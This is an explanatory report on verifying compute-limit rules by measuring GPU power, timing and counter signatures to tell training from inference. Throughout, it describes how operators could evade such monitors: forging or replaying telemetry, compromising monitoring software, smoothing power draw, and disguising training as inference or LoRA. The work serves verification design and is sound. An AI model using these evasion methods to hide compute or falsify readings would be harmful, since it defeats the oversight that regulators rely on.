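# Physical signatures of GPU computation as evidence for verification, and the compute cost of faking them

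## Background: training, inference and the verifier's task

GPUs (graphics processing units) carry out most large-scale AI computation because they can do many thousands of multiplications at once. A physical signature is a pattern that a computation leaves in the power draw, timing or memory use of the GPU that runs it. Researchers in AI governance study these signatures as evidence. Someone who does not trust an AI developer's word could measure them to judge whether the developer's chips are training a new model.

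Suppose a law or treaty limits AI training, and a company with a hall of several thousand GPUs says it uses them only to run a finished model that answers users' questions. An outside inspector, the verifier, has to find out whether this is true, preferably without reading the company's code, its customers' data or the model itself, all of which the company has good reasons to protect. The company is the operator, and whatever it says the GPUs are running is the declared work.

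### One step of training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in matrices. In a forward pass, a GPU takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a row of numbers, multiplies these rows through one matrix after another, and predicts the next token. Inference, which means running a finished model, consists of forward passes and leaves the weights unchanged.

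Training changes the weights in many thousands of small steps. Each step starts with a forward pass over a batch of text whose continuation is already known, so the GPU can compute the error in the model's predictions. The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse order and computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the error would change if that weight moved a little. Finally, the optimizer update moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The usual optimizers also keep one or two running averages per weight, so this phase reads and writes several stored numbers for each weight but does very little arithmetic on them.

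Large runs spread the batch over many GPUs. Each GPU computes gradients from its own share of the text, and the GPUs must then average their gradients over the network, or their copies of the model would drift apart. In a common variant, each GPU updates only a slice of the weights and then sends the new values to the others. The next forward pass then begins, and the cycle repeats at a fairly steady rate. One cycle may take about a second for a small model and several seconds in the largest runs, depending on the batch size and the number of GPUs.

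### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of AI computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. In a forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass needs about twice that because the GPU has to compute gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of every layer, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains in an appendix. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out this count, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, still uses the factor of 6. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes nearer 4N because it trains only a small set of added weights and so skips most of the weight-gradient computation.

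The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones in the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put attention at typically less than 10% of the total compute. That share grows with the length of the text. By the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, attention takes as much compute as all the weights together once the number of tokens in the text reaches twelve times the model's width, or about 98,000 tokens for a width of 8,192. The 6N figure is therefore too low for models that work on very long documents.

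The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers estimate training compute in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by 6. For a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The second is to multiply the number of GPUs by the seconds of use, the peak speed of one GPU and the utilisation, which is the average fraction of that peak in use. For a model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s, which have a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A verifier using the first method has to trust the operator about the size of the model and the amount of text. With the second, an inspector can count the GPUs and time their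 use, so only the utilisation is open to dispute, and physical measurements can help to estimate it.

### What limits the chip in each phase

A GPU's arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth or its communication with other GPUs can limit how fast a computation runs. Arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP a computation performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, determines which of the first two limits applies. An H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOP and move about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so memory bandwidth limits computations below about 295 FLOP per byte and arithmetic speed limits those above it.

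The table applies this to the Commission's model of 3.8 billion weights. The assumptions are that each GPU handles 16,384 tokens per step at half its peak speed, has a network link of 50 gigabytes per second, and moves about 30 bytes per weight in the optimizer update, which is typical for Adam, a widely used optimizer.

| Phase | Work on each GPU | Limited by | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | Arithmetic | 0.25 s |
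| Backward pass | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | Arithmetic | 0.50 s |
| Gradient exchange | 15 GB sent | Network | 0.30 s |
| Optimizer update | 114 GB read and written | Memory bandwidth | 0.03 s |
| Inference: next token for a few users | 7.6 GB read | Memory bandwidth | 0.002 s |

During the forward and backward passes, the arithmetic units are busy and the chip draws a lot of power. During the exchange they may be idle, and power falls. The update is short and uses memory heavily, at about half a FLOP per byte. During inference, the GPU processes a user's question in a forward pass over many tokens at once, which loads the arithmetic units much as training does. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to fetch all the weights from memory again.

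These contrasts are weaker in real systems. Engineers overlap the gradient exchange with the backward pass so that chips do not idle, and companies that serve models batch their users together. With some 300 users in a batch, each weight fetched from memory is used in enough arithmetic to bring an H100 near its balance point. A busy inference server can then draw about as much power on average as a training run. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, address this by using average power and utilisation to find workloads in a training-like range, and patterns over time to classify the ambiguous ones. They also point to the compute required for the backward pass as a constraint that no evader escapes. That constraint is real, but it applies per token, so a meter that shows a GPU at full load does not show whether the GPU processed three tokens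 forward or one token forward and back.

### Rules that would need the check

Most existing compute rules impose duties above a threshold of training FLOP, past which a model counts as potentially dangerous. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure still in the Act's text as of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for such models since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until it was revoked in January 2025. Three states have since adopted the same threshold. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to KPMG, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright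 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A Senate draft would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

None of these laws forbids training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. The EU lets providers estimate their own total compute within a margin of 30%. Relying on developers' own figures may be tolerable while crossing a compute threshold brings only paperwork and safety duties.

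Verification would have to do far more under proposed limits on AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, while existing models could keep serving users. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Monitors would first have to distinguish inference from training. Groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would be allowed only in monitored facilities. At half of peak speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years.

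The treaty is only a proposal, and its drafters concede that the political will for it does not exist. Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, but the US government opposes international regulation (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, October 2026). SB 27, which California legislators introduced in December 2026, is closer to becoming law. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for AI research and development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but object that independent verification of the companies' figures would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

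A legal definition of training can differ from the physical one. Under SB 27, AI agents that do research count towards the cap, although the chip is only running inference. The Commission's guidelines count the forward passes that generate non-public synthetic training data, including data the developer later throws away. A perfect detector of backward passes would miss both. The guidelines also leave out recomputation, in which a GPU repeats part of the forward pass to save memory. Recomputation still uses energy, and a perfect FLOP meter would include it and so overstate the compute that counts under the guidelines.

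### Who evades, and what they fake

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader. One is a cloud tenant, which rents GPUs and controls only the software it runs on them. In this case the cloud company owns the machines, reads the sensors and acts as the verifier, perhaps on a government's behalf. The tenant's main options are to make training look like something else or to split a run across several providers so that none sees a total above the threshold. Splitting the run fails only if each provider can recognise the training on its own machines.

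The other evader is the operator, which owns the hardware and hides training from an outside regulator. It controls the full software stack, decides what runs and when, and houses the verifier's instruments in its own building. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply here only if something in the hardware stops the operator from switching off the counters, altering their values or sending the verifier invented ones. An operator, especially a state, will also want to examine any device it lets in, so the verifier cannot count on keeping the detector's workings secret.

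Either evader can hide work that ran, for example by training a forbidden model and reporting that the hall was idle. Either can also fabricate evidence of work that never ran, such as records of a month of customer traffic. In practice, hiding work often requires fabrication too, because the evader needs an innocent explanation for GPUs that were visibly busy. The two kinds of cheating still call for different checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposed agreements, separates monitoring that catches prohibited work while it runs from audits that catch false declarations afterwards, for instance by running the declared work again.

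*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, combines the two. The verifier first confirms that the declared work is genuine, then adds up the computation it required and compares the total with the amount that power meters and other sensors suggest the data centre did. If the sensors suggest a larger amount, that is evidence of hidden work. The analysis covers thousands of chips in use for months and treats undeclared data centres as a separate problem. Physical signatures at the chip do not help with those, because the verifier cannot have sensors on GPUs it has not found.

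Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation with what exists today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a detector works: the detection rate, which is the share of prohibited work it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of permitted work it flags. In Rahman and Tajdari's baseline test, where no one tried to evade detection, their detector flagged 98.9% of training and 3.06% of everything else.

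When violations are rare, even a 3% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a verifier examines 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are forbidden training. At these rates the detector flags 99 of the 100, along with about 303 of the 9,900 innocent jobs, so about three in four alarms are false. Each false alarm leads to an inspection or an accusation between governments. The verifier can raise the alarm threshold to get fewer false alarms, but will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company, which wants to avoid disturbing paying customers.

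The length of a training run helps the verifier only to a limited extent, because a detector's errors tend to be correlated over time. A workload that looks like inference in one half-minute tends to look like inference in the next, and an evader who finds such a workload will keep using it. A large run lasts weeks and gives the detector thousands of chances to catch it, which would make detection almost certain if the errors were independent. Because they are not, average performance on ordinary jobs is a poor guide to the worst case, and a detection rate can be interpreted only alongside the kind of evader it was measured against.

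## Why a detector known to both sides must rest on physics

How often a detector catches hidden training depends on what the evader knows about the detector. An operator that has never seen it has to guess which measurements matter, but one that knows its inputs, decision rule and alarm threshold can test disguises on its own GPUs until one doesn't trigger the alarm. Security researchers call this knowledge white-box access, and evasion by an operator that has it white-box evasion. Rival states that agree to monitor each other's data centres can hardly avoid granting this access, so their detector has to work despite it.

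### Why each side will want to look inside

A monitoring device would sit beside machines that hold some of a country's most closely guarded software. The host state will worry that the device spies on those machines or can shut them down, and the verifying state will worry that a hidden flaw lets the host cheat. The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* considers, as its hardest case, two hostile states with the world's most advanced hacking abilities, and requires that a verification system leave the monitored facility no less secure than before. The host cannot judge whether a device meets that requirement without examining it.

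Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reached a similar conclusion about a processor that would sit in a tamper-evident enclosure with an AI chip and check the chip's use against agreed rules. They wrote that international agreements may have no single body that every party would trust with a deep view into its AI work. They therefore want the design to be open source, so that outsiders can confirm that it contains no deliberate security flaw or means of secret surveillance or control. Integrating the processor deeply into the AI chip would make it harder to disable but also harder to audit, so they suggest confining it to dedicated blocks of the chip whose design the makers can publish.

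A verifier could try to keep its detection algorithm secret by running it on its own computers, using readings sent from a plain current sensor that the host can inspect. But the readings are sensitive too. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that an observer can recover the architecture of a neural network from a GPU's magnetic emissions. A host therefore has reason to insist that raw recordings stay on site and only the verdict leaves. A verdict from a secret program is also weak evidence in a dispute between governments, because the accused state can say the program was rigged against it, and third countries cannot check. Even if the parties accepted a secret program, the operator would see which of its jobs led to inspections and could infer a good deal about the detection rule.

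### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have known this problem since the nineteenth century, when telegraphy put codebooks into the hands of armies in the field, where the enemy could capture them. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher system must remain secure even if it falls into enemy hands. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put this as "the enemy knows the system". Another of Kerckhoffs's rules was that correspondents must be able to change the key at will. Everything about a good cipher can be public except the key, a short string of symbols that its users can easily replace.

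A detector that has learned from examples has no obvious counterpart to the key. The parties could treat its fitted cut-off values as the key, keeping them secret while publishing the sensor and the general method. But replacing those values after a leak takes new recordings of many workloads, new tests and, if the host insists, a new inspection. The verifier may also never find out about the leak. If secrecy cannot protect the detector, its protection has to come from how hard it is for the operator to change what its GPUs physically do. Even an operator that knows exactly which pattern in the current gives training away still has to train without producing that pattern, which may slow the training down.

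The analogy with ciphers is limited because defeating a detector can take far less compute. Trying every key of a modern cipher would take more compute than anyone could buy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that the most effective disguise they tried against a facility's power meter took about two to four times the compute of ordinary training, which a government could afford.

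### Disaster or baseline?

Rahman and Tajdari test a detector that uses the GPU's own counters. Over five rounds of attack and defence, they let the evader study the detector only in the last. They call this round "a disaster scenario for governance", equivalent to a developer infiltrating the governing agency and stealing the classifier. But if a treaty entitles the operator to inspect the detector, the operator has the classifier from the first day, so every detection rate should be judged against white-box evasion.

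Whether the hiding side knows the detector depends on who is hiding. A cloud company that watches its tenants can keep its classifier secret, and a tenant with a copy has probably stolen it. Between states, the baseline view that the hiding side knows the detector is more realistic. In their study of power meters, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator knows the detector, its parameters, its threshold and the meter's specification, but not the random noise in individual readings. Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier and invited other researchers to defeat it, which is how cryptographers test a cipher.

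When the detector is open, the relevant detection rates are those measured before the defender retrains. In each of Rahman and Tajdari's rounds, the evader attacked the current classifier, and the defender then retrained it on the new attacks. In the white-box round, detection fell as low as 6% against the version the evader had studied. Detection rates were higher after retraining, but the evader had not seen the new version. With an open detector, the operator can wait for the retrained version and study that one. Rahman and Tajdari call for more white-box rounds to find out whether an evader with full access can always win, and how much performance it gives up in doing so.

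### Secrets that the verifier can replace

The baseline view still allows one kind of secret. The parties can publish the sensors and the algorithm while the verifier keeps secret when it will measure and which machines or jobs it will sample, choosing these at random for each audit. These random choices serve as the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. If they leak, the operator benefits for one audit period and the verifier can make new choices with almost no effort, whereas a leaked algorithm helps the operator for as long as the verifier uses it.

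A secret schedule is also easier for the host to accept than a hidden algorithm, because an algorithm inside a monitoring device might contain a spying function and a list of random dates cannot. The verifier can seal the list before the audit and open it afterwards, so the host can check that the sampling followed it.

Secret sampling helps most when the verifier cannot check everything, for example because each check requires rerunning a declared job on trusted machines. If each day of a 90-day training run has a 5% chance of being checked, the chance that the verifier checks none of the 90 days is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. An operator that knew the dates in advance could run only permitted work on those days and would almost certainly escape detection.

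However, a secret schedule doesn't help against a disguise that the detector misses every time. It also adds little to a cheap meter that records continuously, because the operator has no gaps to exploit. Where the schedule does help, the timing must stay secret until the measurement is over. An operator can see a test that occupies the GPU as soon as it starts, so the test must finish, or at least capture its evidence, before the operator can clear away the forbidden work.

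### When a signature is hard to fake

An informed operator can still evade a detector that relies on a physical signature if training does not have to produce the effect, if cancelling or imitating the effect takes few resources, or if the reading is false.

Some physical effects of training are harder to avoid than others. Every arithmetic operation on a conventional chip uses energy, and no engineering can bring that to zero. Today's standard training method requires a backward pass. The optimizer update has to write new weights to memory, but the operator chooses how many weights to train and how often to update them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around a GPU's supply cables and found that this update was the most distinctive sign of training. The disguise they found hardest to detect combined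 inference with LoRA, whose small updates leave a shorter trace.

The iteration cadence, the steady rate at which a large run repeats its training steps, is less strictly necessary. It arises because engineers synchronize all the GPUs in a run, and Kimpson and colleagues limit their method to synchronized training.

An effect that training strictly requires can also occur in other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari measured the arithmetic intensity of 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and found that 101 (35%) fell within the range of training. The power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated responds to a repeating schedule, whatever computation produces it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a run that computed weight updates and discarded them all, and the detector flagged it throughout, as it did real training. When permitted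 work produces the same effect as training, the operator can explain the effect away by declaring that work.

Even an effect that training cannot avoid may never reach the sensor. A battery or other energy store between the GPUs and the meter could smooth out the swings in power. Kimpson and colleagues concede that a large enough store would erase any signature a passive meter could record, and they leave this case out of their model. Training would continue unchanged, so the operator would pay for equipment but lose no compute. A sensor on the GPU's supply cables would still register the swings if the store were further upstream. The cost of cancelling a signature therefore depends partly on where the verifier puts the sensor.

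Imitation is a problem even for energy, which Rahman and Tajdari describe as an involuntary witness and expect to matter more as evaders learn to defeat other features. In their analysis of covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues write the power of a chip as

P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the overhead, such as idle draw and cooling. The verifier reads only P. At one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation, 300 trillion operations per second draw 300 watts above the overhead. At half a picojoule, 600 trillion operations per second draw the same 300 watts. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the supply voltage and even the values that the chip multiplies, all of which the operator controls. A power reading therefore does not even fix the number of operations, although every one of them used energy.

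To deter an operator, faking must take more resources than the forbidden work is worth to it. Whether it does depends on the operator's aims as well as on engineering, and some operators may not care how much faking takes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets a target that does not depend on motives, which is that evasion should be either very likely to fail or too small to matter. By that standard, a signature that an operator can fake is still useful if faking it leaves the operator with too little training to be dangerous.

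All this assumes that the reading is genuine. An operator that can replay an old recording of the GPU's counters does not need to disguise its training. Gargiulo and Kulp write that "no amount of classifier hardening" will help against such manipulation. The verifier can own the sensor, or hardware can protect the counters and sign their values with a cryptographic key, another small secret of the kind Kerckhoffs allowed. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead uses tasks that exercise the GPU's arithmetic units and memory, and whose effects can be observed without trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters.

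### What a learned boundary adds and loses

A detector also has to turn physical measurements into a verdict, and it often learns to do this from examples. Rahman and Tajdari use random forests, as do Gargiulo and Kulp. A random forest is a collection of several hundred decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a recording, such as whether the power varies by more than a certain amount. The trees then vote on whether the recording shows training or other work. Together, the tests form a decision boundary, and their cut-off values come from the example recordings. Physics guarantees that a computation uses energy, but the resulting measurement can still fall on the wrong side of a cut-off learned from examples.

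Kimpson tested two forests published by Gargiulo and Kulp, using new recordings from an H200, the same type of GPU as in their work. One forest had learned only from ordinary workloads, and the other, "hardened" forest had also learned from disguised training. The ordinary forest wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the recordings in which the GPU was reading users' prompts, but it completely missed a run in which training shared the GPU with inference. The hardened forest caught that run but classified every recording of prompt reading as training.

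Kimpson sampled the current more slowly than Gargiulo and Kulp had, which may explain some of the errors but not why two forests disagreed about identical recordings. The physics was the same for both forests, and only their training examples differed. As Kimpson points out, the verifier cannot tell from either forest which outcome to expect.

Such errors may also go unnoticed. In some of Kimpson's tests with a different kind of detector, the monitor missed all the hidden training but raised no false alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to be working. None of the disguises in these tests adapted to the detector, so the tests did not cover the white-box case.

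Claims that rest more directly on physics are safer but can be very weak. Kimpson and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much hidden computation could be consistent with a power reading. The limit needs no classifier, but in the worst case on an A100 it allowed more hidden work than the chip's entire capacity in the declared number format. It also relies on measured ranges for the energy per operation, and an operator that found a way to compute with less energy could fall outside them.

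Gargiulo and Kulp added to their forest a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during the optimizer update. The rule caught most of the disguised LoRA training that the forest had missed. Its threshold also comes from examples, so an operator that knew the rule could try to stay just below the threshold, but would have to alter the update to do so.

### A checklist for signatures

A signature has to meet all three conditions in the table, because an informed operator will look for the cheapest way out.

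| Condition | Question to ask | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden work necessarily causes the effect | Does physics or the mathematics of training require it, or only common practice? | The operator can train in another way that does not produce the effect |
| Cancelling or imitating the effect costs more than the work is worth | What does an operator that knows the detector lose by hiding? | Power smoothing or a permitted workload with the same pattern hides training at little cost |
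| The reading is genuine | Who controls each step between the GPU and the verdict? | The operator can alter, replay or invent readings |

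## Forged readings and disguised workloads

An operator that can change the readings a verifier receives does not have to change the computation. It can train at full speed and send made-up readings that show an idle GPU, or readings recorded earlier while the GPU did permitted work. This takes almost no compute. The detector that Rahman and Tajdari tested uses nine numbers per second from each GPU, or about 780,000 a day. Even if making up each number took a thousand operations, forging a full day's readings would take an H100 less than a microsecond.

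Disguising a workload takes far more compute than forging a reading, because the GPU has to run something different. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four kinds of disguise, which cut the number of training tokens processed per second by 28.1% to 69.3%. At 69.3%, an operator needs about 3.3 times as many GPU-hours to process the same training text. An operator that can forge the reading has no reason to use that extra compute. Any estimate of the FLOP needed for evasion therefore assumes that the whole measurement chain is trustworthy, from the sensor to the program that produces the verdict. If one link fails, the compute multiplier (the compute needed with evasion, divided by the compute needed without it) falls to about 1.

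A reading can reach the verifier through the GPU's own software or through an instrument that the verifier owns.

| Source of the reading | What it measures | Readings per second in the studies below | Where it sits | What needs protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's own counters | Power, temperature, clocks, memory use and data traffic of one GPU | 1 | In the GPU and its server | Firmware, driver, monitoring program and network link |
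| Current probe | Changes in one GPU's supply current | 200,000 to 10 million | On the GPU's supply cable | Probe, cable and recorder |
| Server meter | Total power of one machine | 1 to 10 | At the plug or power supply | Meter, and all other ways to power the machine |
| Facility meter | Total power of a data centre | 20 | On the building's feed | Meter, and any generators or energy stores behind it |

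### Counters that pass through the operator's software

Sensors and firmware on an NVIDIA GPU track its power, temperature and activity. The driver passes these values to the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). A monitoring program on the server collects them from NVML and sends them to the verifier. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari use, and reading them does not measurably slow the workload.

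However, the counters update slowly. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an open-source measuring device, NVIDIA's power sensor updates only about ten times a second, so polling it more often yields no new data. An optimizer update that lasts 0.03 seconds can fall between two readings.

A more serious weakness is the software between the sensor and the verifier. A cloud company can trust the monitoring program on its own servers, but a regulator cannot, because the operator controls all the software there. In a project description on the funding site Manifund, Rahman names flaws in NVIDIA's software libraries as one way to insert false readings. The other way is more basic. The monitoring program shares an operating system with the AI workload, so whoever controls that system can change what the program reports.

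### What would make the counters trustworthy

Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates assume that the operator cannot do this, and they name three protections that a real monitoring system would need.

- **Tamper-resistant read path.** The monitoring program would take its values from a protected part of the GPU's firmware, so that an operator with full control of the server could not substitute others.
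- **Signed telemetry.** The sender would sign the readings with a cryptographic key rooted in the hardware. To prevent replay, each signed message could include a random number that the verifier had only just sent, which an old recording cannot contain.
- **Secure boot of the monitor.** The hardware would confirm that the server runs the approved monitoring program and not, for example, a version that labels everything as inference.

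Signatures are not enough on their own, because a signature proves which device sent a value but not that the device measured it. A GPU with a compromised read path would sign false values.

Some of the components exist. Ansari describes GPUs with keys fused into them at manufacture, secure boot that accepts only signed firmware, and attestation reports, which are signed statements about the state of the device. NVIDIA offers owners of its data-centre GPUs a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, though it does not currently sell a treaty monitor. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). NVIDIA says an open-source program on each server streams power, temperature and utilisation readings to the company's cloud. Once a day or on demand, the service also checks signed evidence from the GPU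 against reference values for its firmware.

NVIDIA's check comes close to what a verifier needs, but the signed evidence concerns the GPU's identity and configuration. NVIDIA describes no signature by the GPU on individual power and utilisation readings, so a GPU with genuine firmware can pass the check while software on the server alters its readings. The check also works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H100 and H200. Since NVIDIA decides whether the evidence passes, a government that distrusts American companies may not accept the result.

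In their 2026 analysis of covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist. Ansari adds that the protected computing mode that could be used to verify a whole workload did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. For now, a verifier that cannot trust the operator needs either its own measuring instrument or tests that don't rely on the GPU's counters, such as those in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*.

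### Instruments that the verifier owns

An external instrument can measure electricity on its way to the GPU without relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. Their coil responds to changes between 34 Hz and 30 MHz, far faster than anything NVML reports. It cannot detect a steady current, and it does not measure voltage, which is also needed to calculate power. A coil can therefore help identify the kind of work a GPU is doing, but a verifier needs a meter to measure total energy use.

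Gargiulo and Kulp recorded ten million values a second. At two bytes per value, that is 1.7 terabytes per GPU per day, which would be hard for a large data centre to store. Their detector did almost as well after they thinned the recordings by a factor of 256. Kimpson recorded about 200,000 values a second with the same model of coil, or 35 gigabytes a day, and could record for hours at a time.

A probe has to sit right beside the GPU. That was easy in these experiments because the H200 NVL is a plug-in card with its own supply cable. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring single chips precisely elsewhere may require a redesigned server, with a device between each chip and its power supply. Putting a sensor on every data-centre AI chip would mean making and installing millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

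Meters further from the chips are simpler to install, and good ones are very accurate. For *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025), researchers connected a calibrated meter to the four power supplies of a server with four H100s and took readings every tenth of a second. By its specification, the meter's error would be about 8 W at a load of 2,000 W spread over the four power supplies. A few standard meters can cover an entire data centre, but the verifier then has to estimate and subtract the power used by CPUs, network equipment and cooling, which adds far more error than the meter does. In Kimpson and colleagues' study of facility power, the simulated meter took 20 readings a second, enough to follow a training cycle of about a second unless equipment between the chips and the meter smooths out the changes in power.

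Even if the verifier owns the instrument, the operator could tamper with it because it is in the operator's building. Gargiulo and Kulp say a probe would need a tamper-resistant readout and probably continuous monitoring on site. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident packaging, cameras, and inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. An accurate meter measures only the power that passes through it, so they also suggest comparing its readings with the building's cooling equipment and heat emissions.

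A genuine reading can also mislead if the verifier compares it with a bad reference. Kimpson found that an operator could make the monitor miss later training, without raising any false alarms, by training a model while the verifier was recording examples of permitted work.

### A secured processor beside the chip

Petrie and Aarne propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which would instead secure the measurement at the chip. Its enclosed processor would observe the AI chip's memory, network traffic, performance counters or power and issue a signed certificate of compliance, so the underlying data would not have to leave the device. They consider power hard to falsify without physical changes and suggest using it to check the other measurements. An early prototype measures power at high resolution.

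The enclosure has to protect both the processor and the chip from tampering by the operator. For verification, Petrie and Aarne think the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering, since an operator could hardly open thousands of enclosures without inspectors noticing. An agreement that restricts future use would need more, such as an enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in. Either type has to let heat out, up to 1,200 W for a single NVIDIA B200. An enclosure could hold one chip, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop, but one break-in gives access to many GPUs, and repairs are difficult if nobody may open the enclosure.

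With flexHEG, forging readings would again burden the operator, who would have to physically break into enclosures and risk discovery rather than do extra computation. It is uncertain how hard and risky this would be. Petrie and Aarne judge that state attackers can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and they find the cost per device difficult to estimate.

They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but they roughly estimated that building the system into new chips and waiting for those chips to replace older ones would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer starts work. Adding a device to existing servers, perhaps in a spare slot or in place of the network card, would be faster, but an attacker could separate it from the chip more easily.

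### Checking the counters against the wall

A verifier can also use an external meter to test the GPU's own counters. Rahman and Tajdari did this with a desktop computer that contained an RTX 5080, a consumer GPU. A smart plug logged the computer's total power once a second while they ran 49 workloads, 36 of them disguised training. For the 13 ordinary workloads, one of which was an idle GPU, they found

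wall power ≈ 0.97 × NVML power + 76 W,

with a typical error of 38 W. An extra watt on the GPU's counter thus went with roughly an extra watt at the wall, while the rest of the computer drew about 76 W. Power supplies lose some energy as heat, so a slope slightly above 1 would have been less surprising. Differences in how hard the workloads used the processor may have pulled it down.

The formula gives a rough test for forged power readings. If the GPU draws 300 W but its counter reports 100 W, the formula predicts 173 W at the wall, while the plug should show about 367 W, a gap of five times the typical error. A forgery of 30 W would go unnoticed in any single reading. Sensor error can also cause a mismatch. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), a study of NVIDIA's built-in sensor on more than 70 GPUs, proposes a special procedure for getting accurate power figures from it, so a verifier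 would have to know each GPU model's normal errors.

Rahman and Tajdari did not forge any readings in this experiment, but their plug measurements showed a side effect of disguising the workload. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68–80 W more than NVML reported for the GPU. Some disguises that manipulated utilisation or made training resemble inference raised this difference to 180–230 W, because they kept the computer's main processor busy. NVML covers only the GPU, so it did not record the extra power. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted all 49 workloads together, the slope rose to 1.50 and the typical error to 62 W.

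The second sensor helped because it covered equipment that the first did not. It would also limit forgery, since an operator could no longer pass off a busy GPU as an idle one. But a wall meter can confirm only one of the nine counters, so an operator could report the true power alongside false figures for memory use and data traffic, and claim that a permitted workload had drawn it.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the burden of evasion adds up as a verifier monitors more layers, such as the chip, the rack and the building. Their desktop test gives only limited support for this. The extra processor load may reflect how they programmed the disguises, and an operator that knew about the meter would try to avoid it. In a rack with dozens of GPUs, normal swings in power could also hide an extra 100 W or so.

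In a follow-up project on Manifund, Rahman plans to surround a machine containing six RTX 3090 GPUs with external sensors: a Rogowski coil, magnetic and temperature sensors, a thermal camera and microphones. The coil costs $150, or 0.5% of the $30,000 H100 price given by Baker and colleagues, although a recorder and tamper protection would add to that. The project description reports no results yet. The available results for external probes come from H200 cards, on which Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished undisguised training from other work with 97% accuracy. They and Kimpson assumed in their experiments that the probe was secure, and nobody tried to tamper with it.

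## Classifying work from the GPU's own counters

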